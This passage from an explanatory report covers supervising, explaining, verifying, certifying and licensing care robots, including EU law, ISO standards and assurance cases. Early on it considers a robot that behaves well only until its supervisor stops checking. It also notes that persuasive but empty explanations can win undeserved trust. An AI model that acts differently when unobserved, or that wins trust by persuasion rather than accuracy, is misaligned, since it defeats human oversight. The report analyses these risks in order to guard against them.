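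Sengupta and colleagues also asked 32 engineering students to divide an hour between monitoring the robot and marking exam papers for pay. The best choice was to monitor for just under 20 minutes. On the first of five attempts, five students came close to this, 18 monitored for longer, and nine monitored so little that the robot chose the risky plan. Most got closer to the best answer in later attempts, but they saw their results after each one. A family may go months without finding out that it checks its robot too rarely.

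Occasional inspection works in this model because the robot anticipates it. The model also assumes that the robot always carries out the plan it shows the supervisor, and that they meet only once. Sengupta and colleagues note that in repeated meetings, a robot might behave well until the supervisor stops checking, then break her trust when more is at stake.

Many learned policies behave the same whether or not they are inspected. A vision-language-action model trained to imitate demonstrations does not adjust its plans to the chance of being checked, so checking 43% of them would catch about 43% of the bad ones. With the payoffs above, the supervisor of such a model should check every plan if more than about one in 20 is bad, and otherwise check none. She has to estimate that error rate by testing.

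### What an explanation lets a user check

Suppose a care robot tells a woman, "I have not brought your evening tablets because my record shows you took them at six." If she knows she was asleep at six, she can tell that the record is wrong. A proof about the robot's program would not reveal this error. An explanation such as "I am taking good care of you" would give her nothing to check.

People may be reassured by a robot whether or not it deserves their trust. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) ran simulated evacuations in which a robot directed people one way while the crowd went another. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot, even when the explanations were uninformative. In the virtual evacuations that Wagner's slides describe, a robot that had taken a roundabout route could win back trust by apologizing or promising to do better. This worked when the robot did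 it as people were deciding whether to follow, but not straight after the mistake. Neither the explanations nor the apologies and promises improved the robot's navigation.

Showing uncertainty can also increase people's trust in a robot. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of passers-by who met a robot that showed it was unsure what to do, ten participants said they trusted it more after the encounter. That may be reasonable if they meant that they trusted it to signal when it needs help. But five participants thought its search for information was part of its training, and they may have expected it to improve even though it was not learning anything.

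A better test of an explanation is whether people make better decisions with it. Suppose a robot gives good advice 80 times and bad advice 20 times. The figures in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 8 | 76 |
| Friendly but uninformative | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| Checkable | 76 | 2 | 94 |

The friendly explanation raises the share of advice that people follow from 72% to 94% and slightly raises the number of correct decisions, but it also more than doubles the number of times they follow bad advice. If bad advice can injure someone, the friendly explanation is worse than none. A study that reported only trust or average accuracy would not reveal this problem.

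In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez discusses AI rationalization, which produces the explanation a person might have given for the same action as the robot's. The method is quick and its explanations are easy to understand, but they aren't meant to describe how the robot decided, and they can be false. Páez distinguishes the subjective trust that this speed and clarity may create from objective trust, which comes from understanding the actual decision process. He warns that making a robot seem more like a person with beliefs and desires can make that process harder to see.

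Páez thinks the amount of opacity we can tolerate depends on what the robot is for, who needs the explanation and what could go wrong. He does not conclude that every robot has to be fully transparent. Someone who wants company from a robot may not care how it chooses its remarks, and knowing might spoil the experience. But health workers responsible for a vulnerable patient need to know how the robot makes its decisions, and so does a developer trying to fix a fault. Páez argues that in high-stakes decisions, the reasons a robot gives should match the process that produced the decision. He offers no formula for balancing usefulness and risk.

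By this argument, a care robot can be opaque about why it suggested a song but not about why it withheld a pill. But the robot may explain both decisions in the same friendly voice, so the person it cares for cannot tell which explanations describe how it actually decided. Engineers can test some explanations by replaying the decision. If the robot said it waited because someone was in the doorway, they can remove that person from the recorded scene and see whether it still waits.

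### Verifying behaviour that should earn trust

In *The Trust-Safety Divide* (2025), Salehi Fathabadi argues that research on safety verification has developed separately from research on human trust. Verification specialists express what they prove in formulas that a hospital administrator cannot read, and those who study how people respond to robots do not connect their findings to any proof of safety. In her example, engineers have proved that a train control system will not cause collisions, but its operators may not understand its decisions and may override it, making the railway less safe.

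The separation is plausible, but her figures are weak evidence that it keeps robots out of use. She cites surveys in which 44% of people were comfortable with businesses using AI and 91% of organisations doubted they were ready to use it safely. Those surveys concern AI in business generally, and people may have many reasons for discomfort besides unreadable proofs.

Her proposal is to write trust-related behaviour into the specification and verify it together with safety. An action $a$ in context $c$ with user $u$ would have to satisfy

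$$\text{Explainable}(a, u) \land \text{Predictable}(a, c) \land \text{Safe}(a, c).$$

Explainability depends on the user's expertise, predictability on the task, and safety on the constraints of the situation, so each term needs a definition that fits the case. For a robot that brings evening tablets, the definitions might look like this.

| Property | What software could verify | What needs a trial with users |
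|---|---|---|
| Safe | The robot never gives a dose after recording that dose | Whether the dosing routine suits the patient |
| Predictable | It always announces where it is going before it moves | Whether she can say correctly what it will do next |
| Explainable | It always gives the recorded reason for withholding a dose | Whether she notices when that reason is wrong |

Salehi Fathabadi wants engineers to define the properties using behaviours that studies have linked to human trust. Following this literally is risky because apologies and empty explanations also increase trust, so a robot could meet the specification by being persuasive. It would be safer to choose behaviours that help people rely on the robot when it is right and stop it when it is wrong.

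She lists calibration among the open problems, along with extending verification tools to cover trust, turning proofs into evidence that ordinary people can understand, and finding out whether any of this improves trust in practice. Engineers can already write part of calibration as a rule. For example, they could require the robot to warn the user whenever it cannot identify a bottle, and use a model checker to verify that its program always does so. Whether the warning works can only be tested with people, and a trial in the first week would not show whether the woman still listens after hearing it every evening for six months.

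## What must be shown before a robot may be sold or used?

The law determines how much a manufacturer must prove mathematically, test, and try out with patients before it can sell a care robot. From 20 January 2027, new robots will come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006.

The Regulation covers most things with powered moving parts, from chainsaws to robots. One exception is household appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, which probably include robot vacuum cleaners. A robot that helps someone out of the bath is harder to classify, and its manufacturer would first have to settle whether the exception applies. If the robot has a medical purpose, EU rules on medical devices may also apply.

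### Who does the checking

The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment covering the robot's intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It must then remove the hazards or reduce the risks, declare that the robot meets the requirements, and attach the CE mark. For most machines, nobody else has to check this before sale, and the exceptions are on two lists.

| Product | Who assesses it |
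|---|---|
| On neither list | The manufacturer |
| On list B, such as devices that detect people | The manufacturer, if it follows officially recognised European standards (or EU specifications) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, an independent body |
| On list A, such as some machine-learning systems that perform safety functions | Always an independent body |

The middle row depends on standards that may not be ready. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) record that in April the European Commission had not yet issued its first decision recognising standards under the new Regulation. Without suitable standards, products on list B will also need assessment by an independent body.

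List A has six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law. Two are for systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. For built-in systems, the independent body only has to assess the learned safety system, not the rest of the robot.

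A care robot might use a vision-language-action model to decide what to do, and a hand-written filter with a laser scanner to keep it away from people. Because the filter performs the safety function, the law may not require anyone outside the company to examine the model. This gives manufacturers a good reason to put the safety function in a small component that engineers can verify, as the Simplex architecture does. But the model still chooses which bottle the robot picks up, and the wrong bottle could do more harm than a collision.

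A manufacturer might instead rely on a network to recognise children so that the robot does not hand them medicine. That network arguably performs a safety function, because the Regulation defines a safety function as one whose failure could increase a risk to someone's health. The manufacturer is the first to classify the network, in its own risk assessment.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". If the phrase covers only systems that keep learning during operation, most machine-learning systems are not on list A, because they stop changing once training ends (Intertek, 2025). Intertek, a testing and certification company, favours a broader reading. Its *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* suggests that a network with fixed parameters may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek would gain business from this reading, and its opinion has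 no legal force. The Commission's own guide might settle the question, but IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, describes the published parts as draft chapters that may still change.

### How the AI Act applies to machines

Some robots would also have had to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but in July 2026 the EU amended both laws so that those requirements generally no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should therefore need only one assessment for a machine and its AI component.

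The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. Manufacturers may therefore work under the Machinery Regulation without these additions for up to 18 months after January 2027.

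The AI Act still covers some uses of AI regardless of the product that contains them. Emotion recognition is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, and the rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. A care robot that estimates from a woman's face whether she is frightened might have to follow these rules.

### What the Regulation requires of a choice

Most of the Regulation's safety requirements are physical.

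| Concern | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Contact and force | Design moving parts to prevent dangerous contact, or fit guards or protective devices |
| Speed | Keep the risk from movement low enough, according to its risk assessment |
| Stopping | Provide a control that brings the robot safely to a complete stop and, in most cases, an emergency stop |
| Falling | Make the robot stable enough not to overturn, and prevent it from dropping what it holds |
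| Choices | Keep a self-evolving robot within its "defined task and movement space", and have it tell operators what it is going to do and why |

The rule in the last row limits the robot's choices but doesn't require them to be good. A robot that brings cleaning fluid instead of cough medicine is still doing its delivery task in the right room. The duty to explain applies "where relevant" and is owed only to operators, the people who install, operate, maintain, clean or move the machine. A woman who gives the robot instructions is presumably an operator, but her visiting grandson may not be.

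The manufacturer of a self-evolving robot must also make it possible to record how software-based safety systems reach their decisions, and to keep each record for a year. The records are only for showing compliance to an authority that asks for them, so a family that wants to know why the robot withheld a dose could not demand them under this rule.

Besides preventing injuries, manufacturers must reduce psychological stress on operators and take account of the stress that contact with the machine may cause. An inspector could cite these requirements if a robot met every speed limit but frightened the person it served. The inspector would have to judge how much fear is too much, because the Regulation gives no measure of it.

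A robot also may not alter its own settings while learning if that could create a hazard. It must identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence when anyone modifies its software. That would help an inspector detect a change like the one-line edit that made Vanderelst and Winfield's helpful robot aggressive.

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A hospital that installs its own policy could take on these duties if the change creates a new hazard that calls for extra protective devices. The definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so it would normally exclude the manufacturer's own monthly updates. The manufacturer remains responsible for the robot's compliance, but this clause does not require it to repeat the assessment each month.

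### What the standards test

The Regulation states aims, and engineers look to standards for methods and numbers. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. The 2025 edition added earlier guidance on robots that work close to people. That guidance offers two main approaches. Engineers can limit how hard the robot presses or strikes a person, with different limits for different parts of the body, or they can make the robot slow down and stop before the person reaches it.

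The second approach requires a calculation. Suppose a robot moves toward a person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.6 seconds and 0.35 m to stop. If nobody measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, so she covers 0.96 m in that time. The robot has to begin stopping when she is at least 1.31 m away, plus allowances for measurement errors and for her reach. This calculation gives a clear pass or fail, but it doesn't test whether the robot had a good reason to approach her.

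ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including those that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people. Its 2014 edition lists incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. For example, a robot that carries only one dose at a time cannot hand over a week's tablets by mistake. The standard does not set an acceptable rate of wrong decisions. A new edition was awaiting final approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a trade magazine's guide.

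A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a wheeled one usually stays upright. Neither standard was written for this problem. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers normally have to cut the power to a machine's motors once it has stopped. They may keep the power on where operation requires it, if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. A humanoid that has stopped next to someone needs that exception to stay upright, and it still needs a safe way to respond when its battery runs out.

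ISO 25785-1, a standard in development, will cover industrial mobile robots that need continuous control to keep their balance, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards at the US automation trade association A3, described the project to ZDNet Korea (2026). The committee could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid, so it chose a category based on the hazard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. The project was approved in May 2025, and the committee aims to publish in about May 2028, more than a year after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. The standard is for industrial robots, so a humanoid that helps at home would need a different one.

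IEEE 7001, published in 2021, describes levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders, certifiers and accident investigators. At one level for users, a person can ask the robot why it has just done something. At the next, she can ask what it would do in some other situation. For example, a nurse could ask what the robot would do if a patient refused her tablets. The standard does not specify what the robot should do in that case, and the nurse might well object to its answer.

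### The United States and China

No single American law requires approval before a company sells a robot for general use. Employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and manufacturers of consumer products must report defects that could cause substantial harm. A robot intended to diagnose or treat patients may count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews many such devices before sale. Otherwise, safety depends largely on voluntary standards and the threat of lawsuits.

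Some of them would like to keep it that way. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid manufacturer Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding rules. Her company has an obvious interest in the outcome. But Franklin told ZDNet Korea that companies have to follow voluntary standards once customers or regulators ask for certification.

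China's 2026 standards system for humanoid robots is a plan for a set of standards covering components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. Robots are not tested against the plan itself. What a manufacturer must show will depend on the individual standards and on whether the government makes them compulsory.

### A small assurance case

A robot could meet every limit on force and speed and still give a woman her tablets twice. To address such problems, UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, an assurance case about safety. The manufacturer must argue that its product is acceptably safe for a stated use, give evidence for each step, and have somebody independent assess the argument. The standard lists many things to consider but leaves the choice of technology and tests largely to the manufacturer.

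In an invented case for a care robot, the top claim is that the robot will give a woman in one particular flat a second dose of her evening tablets on fewer than one evening in 100,000. The argument is that this could happen only if the program ignored its record of the first dose, or if the record was missing and the scale under the pillbox failed to stop the robot.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
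|---|---|---|
| The program never gives a dose after recording that day's dose | A model checker found no run that breaks this rule | Proof |
| The program fails to record fewer than one dose in 1,000 | The robot recorded all 2,995 doses in staged handovers | Test |
| When a record is missing, the scale fails to stop the robot fewer than one time in 100 | Engineers deleted 299 records, and the scale stopped the robot every time | Check of a monitor used during operation |

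Multiplying the last two rates gives one in 100,000. Each rate holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The multiplication assumes the two failures are independent. If whatever prevents the recording also tends to upset the scale, the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

The weakest assumption is that all her tablets come from the pillbox. Suppose her daughter visits on one evening in 200 and gives her the tablets from a packet in the kitchen. The robot has no record of this and the scale shows no dose missing from the pillbox, so it gives her another dose. All three pieces of evidence are still correct, but the rate of double doses is 500 times the claimed limit. More staged handovers would not help. The family could lock the packet away or agree to tell the robot about every dose, but the case would then need evidence that they do so.

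A nurse could find this gap in a few minutes because the argument is written down, which is the main advantage of an assurance case. She might also notice that the claim does not cover missed doses, so a robot that never gave any tablets would satisfy it.

A written argument can also make people wrongly confident that a machine is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft with a safety case caught fire in the air and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An assessor should therefore look for reasons the top claim might be false, as well as check the evidence the manufacturer chose to present.

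### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case goes out of date when the robot, its surroundings or the evidence changes, and engineers often update it by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, published in November 2025, presents a tool that automates part of this work for a nuclear inspection robot. It works as follows:

1. An engineer changes a formal requirement and saves the file.
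2. The tool reruns PRISM, the model checker that calculates probabilities.
3. It redraws the argument, with a top claim that the robot meets the whole set of requirements and a separate branch for each one.
4. It attaches PRISM's result to each branch as evidence.

This prevents an engineer from changing a requirement and leaving an old result in the argument. But somebody still has to judge whether the requirements are the right ones. For several of them, PRISM calculates only a probability, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone, and a person must decide how high that probability may be before it can count as evidence of safety.

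The tool also cannot tell whether a formula matches its description. One requirement is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to a cautious mode. The published formula is

$$P_{\ge 1}\,[\Diamond(\text{warning} \land \text{cautious})],$$

which requires only that, at some point, there is warning-level radiation and the robot is in cautious mode. A robot that responded to the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy it. The researchers' other model checker tests whether every radiation reading leads to the right speed command, and that check would expose the fault. However, engineers have to link its results to the argument by hand.

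So far, the researchers have built only the part used before deployment. In the full design, monitors would update a confidence score for each claim while the robot is working and reopen the claim if the score fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. Each claim would also include an estimate of the work needed to renew its evidence, so engineers could plan what to redo after an update. In the tablet case, the scale might reveal three missing records in one month. At the claimed rate, the expected number is about 0.03, so the engineers should reopen the second step without waiting for a double dose. The researchers leave learned components to future work.

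### A licence for robots

Another proposal is to license a robot's decisions the way governments license drivers and pilots. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft and license its pilot separately, because a sound aircraft is dangerous with an incompetent pilot at the controls. When software takes over the pilot's decisions, approving the machine alone omits the check on decision-making that the pilot's license provided.

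A licence could cover particular tasks and be extended as the robot gains experience. A care robot might first get permission to fetch meals while a carer is in the house, then to work alone during the day, and only later to handle medicine. The licensing authority could withdraw one permission without banning the robot. It would not need to understand how the robot's software works, just as a driving examiner doesn't need to understand how a learner's brain works.

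A short driving test works because human abilities and motives tend to come together in familiar ways. If a learner stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat, the examiner can assume that she would also stop for one in a yellow coat, and that she doesn't want to hit anybody. A learned policy may not share those patterns. Some vision-language-action models fail when a scene changes slightly, so a robot could choose the right medicine 20 times in a test and the wrong one when somebody turns the bottle round.

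One option is a much longer test. Requiring 3,000 trials of every learner driver would be unreasonable, but one test of that length could cover thousands of robots with the same hardware and software. The result would apply only until the next update, and only to homes similar to those in the test.

Another objection is that the assessor may depend on the manufacturer. When Nevada officials tested a Google driverless car in 2012, Google chose the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions. The car passed even though Google's engineers had to take control twice. An authority that assesses a care robot may also have to rely on the manufacturer's simulator, accident records and list of known weaknesses.

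Under the Machinery Regulation, independent bodies may not design or sell the machines they assess, and their assessors' pay may not depend on the number of assessments or their results. These rules protect an assessor from financial pressure, but she may still see only the situations the manufacturer chose to test. To see others, she could buy a robot from a shop, choose her own scenarios without telling the manufacturer, and calculate the scores herself, as the regulator does in Sakano and colleagues' ROVER. She would need a budget and a laboratory with a kitchen, a bathroom and several kinds of medicine bottle.
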